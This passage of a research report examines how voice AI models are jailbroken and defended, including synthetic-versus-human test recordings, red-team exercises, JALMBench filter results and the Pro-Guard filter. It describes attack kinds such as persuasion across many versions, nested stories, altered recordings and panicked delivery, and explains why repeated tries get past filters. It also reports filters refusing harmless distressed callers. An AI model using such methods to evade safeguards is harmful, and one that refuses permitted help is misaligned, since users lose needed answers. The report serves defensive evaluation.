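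None of this involved harmful requests, but it matters for jailbreaks because a model has to work out what the user finally wants before it can decide whether to refuse. That is harder when someone asks for something harmful, partly withdraws it and rephrases it than when a synthesiser reads one tidy sentence.

Synthetic speech can also contain flaws that human speech doesn't. According to *The State Of TTS* (2025), people trying to tell real voices from synthetic ones notice artefacts that ordinary listening tests miss. A model might react to these artefacts too. When Ivry and Watanabe re-synthesised harmless turns without changing the words, automatic safety scores rose slightly but consistently, by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original conversations were also synthetic, so the result shows that changing the synthesiser can affect a test, but it doesn't measure how much synthetic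 speech differs from human speech. OpenAI noted that some of GPT-4o's mistakes in its tests could come from the synthesiser misreading the text.

Tuncer and colleagues measured the gap for speech recognition. They had synthesisers read the sentences from 507 Turkish recordings, then calculated how many real recordings each synthetic set was worth. This is the number n for which

E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|

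W is a recogniser's error rate on all the real recordings, Ŵ(n) is its error rate on n of them chosen at random, and W(S) is its error rate on the synthetic set. If a synthetic set is worth nine recordings, its error rate is therefore as far from W as the error rate on nine randomly chosen real recordings would be on average.

One synthesiser's stock voices were about as useful as nine human recordings. The best synthetic set imitated each original speaker and the noise and sound quality of the recording. It was as useful as 122 human recordings with six recognisers and 70 with 19.

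The recognisers' error rates on the stock voices were 5.7 percentage points too low on average. Generating more sentences with those voices wouldn't have helped much, because a larger sample reduces random error but not consistent error. The synthesiser that imitated the speakers most closely produced such clear speech that its clones were only as useful as three or four human recordings.

Rankings were more consistent between synthetic and real speech. Across 19 recognisers, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, where 1 means the same order. If refusals follow the same pattern, synthetic speech is better for comparing the safety of two models than for estimating how often either one fails. Very clear speech would also produce fewer accidentally safe answers, because the model would mishear less often.

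### When people read the same words

*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) compared synthetic and human speech in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Three people recorded 100 maths questions that a synthesiser had also read. GPT-4o mini's audio model correctly answered 95% of the questions when they were asked in the synthetic voice and an average of 96% in the human voices. Qwen2-Audio scored 47% and 49%. The measures of sycophancy were also close, differing by at most about six percentage points.

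The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is a pilot by Qian and Li, in which three people each recorded the same 20 requests. When the speakers acted panicked, 25 of the 60 recordings got a harmful answer (42%), compared with 38 of 95 synthetic ones (40%). When they sounded commanding, 19 of 60 did (32%), compared with 29 of 95 synthetic ones (31%).

The match is less impressive than it looks, because 60 recordings of 20 requests aren't 60 independent trials. If a request gets a harmful answer when one person reads it, it is more likely to get one when the others do. All 25 successes could have come from nine requests, eight that worked for everyone and one that worked for a single speaker. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials such a sample is equivalent to:

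effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the number of recordings, m is the number of recordings per request, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same request. With n = 60, m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the sample is equivalent to 30 independent trials. If all three recordings of a request always gave the same result, it would be equivalent to 20. The recordings also share speakers. With 20 recordings per person, a correlation of only 0.05 between results for the same speaker would by itself cut the effective sample to about 31.

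With 60 independent trials, the margin of error around 42% would be about 12 percentage points either way. With 20, it would be about 22 points, so the true rate could be between about 20% and 63%. Qian and Li acknowledge that the recordings aren't independent and present the figures as descriptive.

A bigger problem is that they give no success rate for the same people reading the same requests calmly, which is the comparison their claim about synthetic speech depends on. If the 20 requests in the pilot were easier than average, they might have succeeded often in any voice. The pilot therefore shows that people got harmful answers while acting panicked, but not that the acting was the reason.

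### Through the air or straight into the model

Most tests feed a sound file directly to the model, but someone using a phone speaks across a room into a microphone. To imitate this, Qian and Li played recordings through a smartphone one metre away in a quiet room. The model still gave harmful answers, but less often than with direct input. They don't give the rates because they lacked complete counts, so the size of the drop is unknown. It is also unclear whether the model refused more often or understood less.

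Testing with audio files sent directly to the model is realistic for an attacker who uses a developer interface, but it may overestimate what someone could do by playing the same file to a phone. Playback isn't a full substitute for a live speaker either, because the loudspeaker adds distortion and a recording can't adapt to the assistant's replies.

Adding room sound by computer doesn't reliably make a test more realistic. When Tuncer and colleagues gave one synthesiser's stock voices the sound quality of the real recordings, the worth of those voices rose from 9 recordings to 45. The worth of another synthesiser's voices fell from 56 to 26, because they were already about as hard to recognise as real speech.

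### Accents in human recordings

RedVox, the test with human recordings in five languages, offers a check on the accent results from synthetic speech. Its English speakers were 5 native and 13 proficient non-native speakers. Savoldi and colleagues ranked answers from best to worst as safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe, then compared the two groups using

r = P(non-native speaker's answer is worse) − P(native speaker's answer is worse)

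for a randomly chosen answer from each group. A value of zero means neither group got worse answers overall.

The difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models, but in three of those it was negligible (r below 0.1). Together with the two models where it wasn't significant, these make up the five for which the paper reports negligible or non-significant bias. The difference was small for Gemma 4 and Voxtral, and medium for GPT-realtime-2 (r = 0.35). GPT-realtime-2 gave non-native speakers more answers that were safe by accident, which suggests that it understood them less well, not that it was more willing to help them with something harmful.

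Savoldi and colleagues contrast this with the strong accent effects that Roh and colleagues found using synthetic voices. But ordinary regional accents made almost no difference in Roh and colleagues' clean recordings, so the two studies' results are more alike than the contrast suggests. RedVox can't settle the matter, because its contributors worked at European institutions and only five were native English speakers. If one of those five had a poor microphone, that could have noticeably affected the comparison.

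The human recordings also provide little evidence that men's voices are generally better at getting harmful answers, as synthetic male voices were in *StyleBreak*. Six of the eight models showed no significant difference between men and women. GPT-realtime-2 gave worse answers to men, and Phi-4-Multimodal to women.

### Why human recordings are scarce

The human recordings in RedVox required 52 unpaid volunteers from seven institutions, who recorded themselves through a web page. To limit their exposure to distressing material, Savoldi and colleagues gave each person about 30 to 40 prepared entries, encouraged short sessions and breaks, and let people skip any entry. After discarding 32 recordings with no detectable speech, they had 135 minutes of human speech. Because the volunteers read the harmful part aloud from text, even these recordings probably contain less hesitation and self-correction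 than ordinary conversation.

The team asked volunteers separately for consent to take part and consent to publish. Half refused consent to publish, so the public version contains only 26 voices. Researchers have to accept a restrictive licence to use it.

A survey afterwards helps explain the refusals. On average, the volunteers were comfortable writing harmful text and even publishing it, but 61.5% said they would be uncomfortable or very uncomfortable releasing recordings of their own voice saying such things. Most (56.4%) said that speaking the requests made them feel more personally responsible than writing them would have, and another 23.1% said it probably did. Asked whether they worried that someone might identify their voice, 43.6% said yes and 17.9% said probably. Some also had trouble finding a private place to say the requests aloud. The percentages fit 39 respondents, so about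 a quarter of the volunteers apparently didn't answer. All the volunteers worked on speech or AI safety, and people outside the field might be even less willing.

Nearly half of the respondents wanted software to disguise their voices. That would protect them, but it could also remove the accent or emotion that a tester wanted to study. A realistic clone of a volunteer's voice can also identify the person. Savoldi and colleagues suggest keeping the recordings private and letting developers submit their models for testing, but they had no long-term funding for such a service.

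### GPT-Live's two tests

OpenAI can use recordings that outside researchers can't get. For GPT-Live, it ran one test on recordings users had agreed to share, after removing personal information. For a second test, it generated requests from its safety policies, including rare and borderline cases, and converted them to speech. The table gives the published safety scores for the six categories both tests cover. Higher is safer, and the maximum is 1.

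| Category | Advanced Voice Mode, user recordings | GPT-Live-1, user recordings | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
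| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Averaged over these categories, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.22 higher than its predecessor on the synthetic requests but only 0.04 higher on the user recordings. For emotional reliance, the score rose on the synthetic requests and fell on the user recordings, although the drop wasn't statistically significant.

OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic test may not carry over to real use. The test presents clear, deliberately constructed risks, while the long, persistent conversations in the user recordings are often more ambiguous. These differences are in what people say rather than how their voices sound. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a human voice, because the requests differ and GPT-Live may have received only transcripts of the recordings. A synthetic voice reading a real user's side of a long conversation might represent that user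 better than a human actor reading an invented request.

Both tests probably also exaggerate the improvement, because they target the older models' known failures. A new model that was no safer overall but failed on different requests would still tend to score higher.

### Can testers trust the judge?

A tester with good recordings still has to label the answers. Judge models that read text agree with people fairly well, but people don't always agree with one another. In RedVox, agreement between two human annotators was 0.78 with two labels and 0.65 with three, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only nine of the 250 answers in the sample were unrelated to the request, so it provides little evidence of how well the judge recognises such answers, which are safe by accident. For VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues compared language-model judges with three human annotators on 480 answers. Overall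 agreement was 0.78, and the ranking of the tested models changed little from judge to judge.

Ivry and Watanabe's human raters recognised 97% of harmful conversations but also flagged 15% of harmless ones as harmful. The raters knew they were looking for harm, which may have made them overcautious.

Transcription errors add to the problem. Ivry and Watanabe measured a judge's sensitivity by how much its safety score dropped when a conversation contained a harmful turn, at the severity level where it dropped least. Llama 3.1, which read only text, scored 0.457 with exact transcripts and about 0.28 with transcripts from either of two versions of Whisper, even though those transcripts had word error rates of only about 2% and 5% in the harmful turns. Ivry and Watanabe's explanation is that a few words often carry the harm, so one mistake can remove the evidence. The more accurate version of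 Whisper didn't give better results, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee a reliable judgment.

This matters most for tests like DuplexJail, which transcribed the model's spoken answers before judging them. If a model also outputs its answer as text, the tester can give the judge that text, although it may differ from what the user heard.

Judges that listen to the audio avoid transcription errors, but they weren't more sensitive. With audio alone, MERaLiON scored 0.229 and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.154, both below Llama with imperfect transcripts. But across the models, judges ranked the severity of hateful and deceptive speech better when they had audio as well as text.

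A listening judge can also react to irrelevant sounds. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of speech quality, not safety. When two clips differed only in volume, all five judges that compared clips in pairs tended to prefer the louder one. They also preferred wordier speech more strongly than people did, and on average they slightly preferred a happy voice to a neutral one, while people preferred the neutral voice. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the sound that had changed their choice, so reading them would rarely reveal the problem.

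For instructions about crime, a judge that reads the exact text of the answer is probably the better choice. A test of imitation or singing needs a judge that listens. The tester should at least equalise the volume and check a sample of that judge's decisions against those of human listeners.

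## How do providers block harmful speech, and does it work?

A live voice assistant starts speaking before its answer is complete, so its developer must either make the user wait or let them hear part of an answer that a filter may then reject.

A simplified calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a filter needs w seconds of speech to recognise a harmful answer and c seconds to reach a decision, and the assistant prepares its words h seconds before playing them. The user then hears about

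max(0, w + c − h)

seconds of the harmful answer. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say. If the filter needs the whole sentence and 0.2 seconds to decide, and the assistant works one second ahead, the user hears 5.2 seconds, or 13 words. A filter that decides twice as fast saves only a tenth of a second. Preparing words further ahead saves more, but in a full-duplex conversation the user may interrupt and make those words useless.

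The first 13 words of instructions for a crime are probably useless, but a slur or a sexual remark to a child does its harm in one or two words. For these, a developer has to rely more on the model not saying them in the first place.

### GPT-Live's safeguards

Safety training adds no delay, because the model itself produces the refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-Live with the same infrastructure as its main text models. The company also added dedicated training for the main risk areas and trained the model to behave appropriately with teenagers, according to its launch announcement.

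The live checks can respond in several ways, from steering a reply to ending the call, and can also show sources of help as text. Milder options make sense because the checks will sometimes be wrong. Steering a reply by mistake does little harm, but hanging up on someone who is talking about suicide could be dangerous. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support messages to voice, including the offer of a crisis helpline. Parents can also turn off voice for a teenager's linked account, and OpenAI may notify them about signs of suicidal intent.

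OpenAI also monitors for abuse and can act against accounts. For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can end a call or make the service worse for someone who keeps trying. This kind of enforcement doesn't have to work within seconds. It targets the attacker's main advantage, the freedom to try again, because each failed attempt leaves a record. But attackers can practise elsewhere. In tests by Chen and colleagues, persuasive requests developed on an open model often worked on a commercial one.

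GPT-Live's own abilities are limited too. At launch it couldn't run code and had few tools except through the models it passed work to. OpenAI said it would reassess its protections against cyberattacks before adding more abilities.

### What OpenAI's testers tried

OpenAI tested GPT-Live in several languages with a red team, a group of people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team included employees and outsiders. They first attacked a version with no safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline, then did two more rounds as the training improved. Their attacks covered voice-specific risks, such as impersonation and speaker identification, as well as scams, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model.

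This was a demanding test of the safety training because the testers worked without the live checks, which could have hidden failures. OpenAI concluded that its fixes were robust, but doesn't give the number of testers, attempts or failures.

The rest of the system is harder to assess. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability m, and the live checks stop a share d of those answers, the chance that the user hears one in full is

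m × (1 − d)

OpenAI's published safety scores relate to how often the model produces harmful answers. The company hasn't published figures for what share of those answers its automated checks catch, how often the checks interrupt harmless conversations, or how much a user hears before the checks cut in. Nor has it said whether the checks were running during the scored tests. The checks may be least likely to catch harmful answers when they are needed most, because an answer subtle enough to get past the model's training may also look harmless to a filter.

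Free users get a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, which scored lower than GPT-Live-1 in all six categories of the test based on users' recordings. The gap ranged from 0.01 for personal data to 0.06 for mental health. On the synthetic requests, the smaller model usually scored slightly lower and never scored higher. Like GPT-Live-1, it did much better than its predecessor in most of those categories.

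These results are for the July models and don't measure GPT-Live-1.1, which has a separate system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have used GPT-Live-1.1 since 15 October, and developers got access in November, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). OpenAI describes the newer model as better at following instructions and at recognising letters and digits.

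Products that other companies build on GPT-Live may also differ from ChatGPT in how well they block harmful speech. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, a developer can have GPT-Live-1 pass reasoning and tool use to another company's model. If that model refuses harmful requests less reliably, the whole assistant could be easier to jailbreak.

### Alibaba's tests of its own model and two rivals

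Alibaba's technical report *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) gives safety results for a full-duplex system. The system differs from GPT-Live in that one model controls when the system talks, another writes the reply as text, and a third component speaks it. A developer could therefore check the text before the user hears it, though the reply still streams out during the conversation.

Alibaba tested the models with speech and judged their written replies. It used Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a model should decline or handle carefully, along with a Chinese version. For longer conversations, it built 200 attacks in each language. It compared its new model with its previous one, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and SeedDuplex, another real-time voice model.

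| Model | Safe on Do-Not-Answer | Safe on Chinese version | Successful long attacks, English | Successful long attacks, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 88.6% | 81.6% | 30.0% | 42.0% |
| SeedDuplex | 78.0% | 69.5% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime | 91.8% | 83.5% | 63.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | 95.0% | 90.6% | 23.5% | 26.0% |

Alibaba's previous model looked slightly safer than GPT-Realtime-2 on single requests, but about twice as many long attacks succeeded against it. A provider that published only the single-request scores would have misled buyers about which model was harder to jailbreak.

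The improvement from version 3.0 to 3.1 is large, but Alibaba designed the long attacks itself and hasn't published an analysis of whether similar material got into the training data. It also ran GPT-Realtime-2 at a low-effort setting, so the comparison between Alibaba's own two versions is probably fairer than the one between companies.

Alibaba then had five people attack the new model, each holding one conversation in each of ten risk categories and changing tactics in response to its replies. An automatic judge rated 46 of the 50 conversations (92%) as safe, compared with 48 (96%) for GPT-Realtime-2. With so few conversations, the true rate for Alibaba's model could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%, so the human test doesn't show which model is safer.

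Test results depend heavily on the attackers. GPT-Realtime-2 failed in 30% to 42% of Alibaba's prepared attacks but in only 4% of the conversations with human testers. The testers may have lacked the skill or persistence built into the prepared attacks, or they may have attempted different things. Customers therefore learn little from a provider's report that its red team seldom succeeded unless the report also describes what the team did.

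Results also vary by subject. Alibaba's model handled 95.2% of requests for help with illegal activities as intended, but only 85.7% of mental health crises and 83.7% of cases involving false or misleading information. GPT-Realtime-2's lowest score was 71.6%, for emotional dependence and for treating the model as human. GPT-Live also scored lowest on emotional reliance in OpenAI's tests on user recordings. A model can refuse a request for a bomb recipe, but a lonely user needs a warm reply that doesn't encourage dependence. It is harder to train a model to give such a reply, or a filter to recognise when a reply falls short.

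Some voice assistants also act for the user, and developers can control actions more firmly than speech. For example, software can hold a money transfer until it passes a permission check, whatever the model has just said aloud. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* therefore distinguishes the rules a model has learned from the permissions the surrounding software enforces, and warns that its safety scores measure only the learned rules.

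### Filters and warning prompts

*JALMBench* offers the broadest published measurement of defences for audio models. It tested five defences on ten open and two commercial models. Two of the defences were filters that examine the model's answer, Llama Guard 3 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. The other three were system prompts that tell the model to reject malicious requests, adapted from AdaShield, FigStep and JailbreakBench, which come from work on other kinds of model. The table gives the average success rate of spoken requests across the 12 models.

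| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Azure | AdaShield prompt | FigStep prompt | JailbreakBench prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 21.5% | 0.4% | 12.6% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| Nested story | 21.8% | 2.5% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Altered recording, 18 versions | 45.4% | 11.2% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| Persuasion, 40 versions | 90.4% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 57.2% | 74.6% | 82.5% |
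| Repeated rewriting, 30 rounds | 96.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Average of all nine tests | 53.7% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 40.5% | 43.7% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped nearly all the harmful answers to plain requests and most of those to nested stories, but it did little against persuasion. Part of the reason is that the attacker needs only one of 40 versions to get through. If a filter catches 90% of harmful answers and 10 of the 40 versions draw a harmful answer, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A filter can therefore catch most harmful answers and still barely lower the success rate of an attacker who tries many versions.

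Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of altered recordings from 45.4% to 11.2% even though the attacker had 18 tries. Those recordings all contained the original blunt request, which tends to get an equally direct answer. A persuasive request may lead the model to phrase its answer as research or safety advice, which would be harder for a filter to recognise as harmful.

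The choice of filter also mattered. With Azure's filter, 12.6% of plain requests still got a harmful answer, about 30 times the rate with Llama Guard 3. Microsoft lets customers adjust its filter, so a stricter setting might have let fewer harmful answers through, but with more false alarms.

*JALMBench* concludes that filters usually improve safety more than prompts do, but its averages don't support this. The two filters lowered the overall jailbreak success rate by 18.0 and 10.6 percentage points, and the three prompts lowered it by 19.6, 13.2 and 10.0, an average of about 14 points for each type of defense. All of these reductions may be overstated by around two points, because the undefended average includes a rate of 42.3% for spoken DAN prompts, whereas the paper's results for individual models average about 23%.

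A filter that doesn't stop an attack can still slow it down. Among attacks that still succeeded with Azure's filter in place, the average number of tries rose from 12.7 to 18.9 for persuasive attacks and from 58 to 118 for random alterations of a recording. A program can easily make the extra attempts, but someone speaking to a phone would have to say several more prepared arguments aloud, and a provider that watches for repeated abuse would have more chances to notice.

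The effect on ordinary users is less clear. The researchers gave the models 455 spoken multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The AdaShield prompt lowered accuracy by up to 6.3%, and the filters made almost no difference. But general-knowledge questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so a filter could pass this test and still block a nurse's question about overdoses. The researchers also judged written answers, so their results show whether a filter recognised harm, but not how many words a listener would have heard before it did.

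Prompts take effect before the assistant speaks, so they don't need to interrupt it. But they depend on the model following them, and two of the full-duplex models in DuplexJail couldn't use a system prompt.

### A filter that also reacts to tone

Qian and Li, who reported that a panicked voice greatly weakened Qwen2-Audio's refusals, built a small experimental filter called Pro-Guard that takes delivery into account. It combines the risk in the words, how unusual the delivery is, and signs of risk in the model's response. The full version needs the model's internal scores for possible first words, but a lighter version works with models that outsiders can reach only through a developer interface.

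Qian and Li compared this defence with three others. TDNF adds noise to the recording to disrupt any hidden manipulation. SmoothGuard makes several noisy copies of the recording and combines the model's answers to them, and Immune steers the model's choice of words as it generates an answer. Qian and Li measured over-refusal with 500 harmless utterances in emotional voices.

| Defence | Success rate | Harmless utterances refused | Delay |
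|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | not given | none |
| TDNF | 14.7% | 8.4% | 50 ms |
| Immune | 12.6% | 4.6% | 350 ms |
| SmoothGuard | 9.5% | 4.0% | 420 ms |
| Pro-Guard, light version | 6.3% | 2.8% | 180 ms |
| Pro-Guard, full version | 3.2% | 2.0% | 280 ms |

The fastest defence refused harmless speech most often and let through the most attacks. The light version of Pro-Guard would have increased GPT-4o's average response time at launch by more than half, a delay that would be noticeable in conversation.

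Qian and Li call these results pilot evidence, with good reason. The success rates all match whole numbers out of 95 requests, which would mean that only three requests separate the two versions of Pro-Guard. They tested the filter at a single sensitivity level and on one open model. Llama Guard 3 is part of the light version and was also one of the three judges that labelled the answers, so the evaluation was not fully independent of the filter. When attackers adapted to the defence, the success rate rose to the low teens.

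Qian and Li also tested the filter with parts removed. Removing the check on the words weakened it most, followed by removing the check on delivery. So even against an attack that changes only the tone of voice, checking the words was the most useful defence. This is encouraging for developers who have no audio filter, particularly since other teams did not find the panic effect that Pro-Guard is meant to stop.

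At a false refusal rate of 2.8%, the light version would turn away about 28 of every 1,000 distressed callers who asked harmless questions. Some of them might be asking how to stop bleeding or whom to call about a suicidal friend. A filter that treats panic as a warning sign should probably lead such callers to a safer kind of help instead of refusing to answer.

### Training on speech instead of blocking it

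Better training would avoid much of this delay. The retraining of three open Qwen models described earlier suggests that developers can train a model to refuse harmful spoken requests more reliably without making it refuse many more harmless ones.

Alibaba's training includes a step that could carry refusals from text into speech. The voice model answers a spoken request while a text model receives the same request in writing. At each point in the answer, training moves the voice model's probabilities for the next token towards the text model's. If the text model would refuse, this pushes the voice model to refuse the spoken version too. Alibaba presents the method mainly as a way to transfer knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. It didn't measure the effect on refusals separately, so the method's share of the improvement in version 3.1 is unknown.

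When Alibaba trained the model to use tools, it also included requests the model should carry out and requests it should refuse. In one kind of task, the model has to make a permitted change to a database. In another, the rules forbid the request, and the model has to explain its refusal and leave the database alone. Software then checks the database, so the model gets no credit for refusing an allowed request, or for refusing politely but making the forbidden change anyway.
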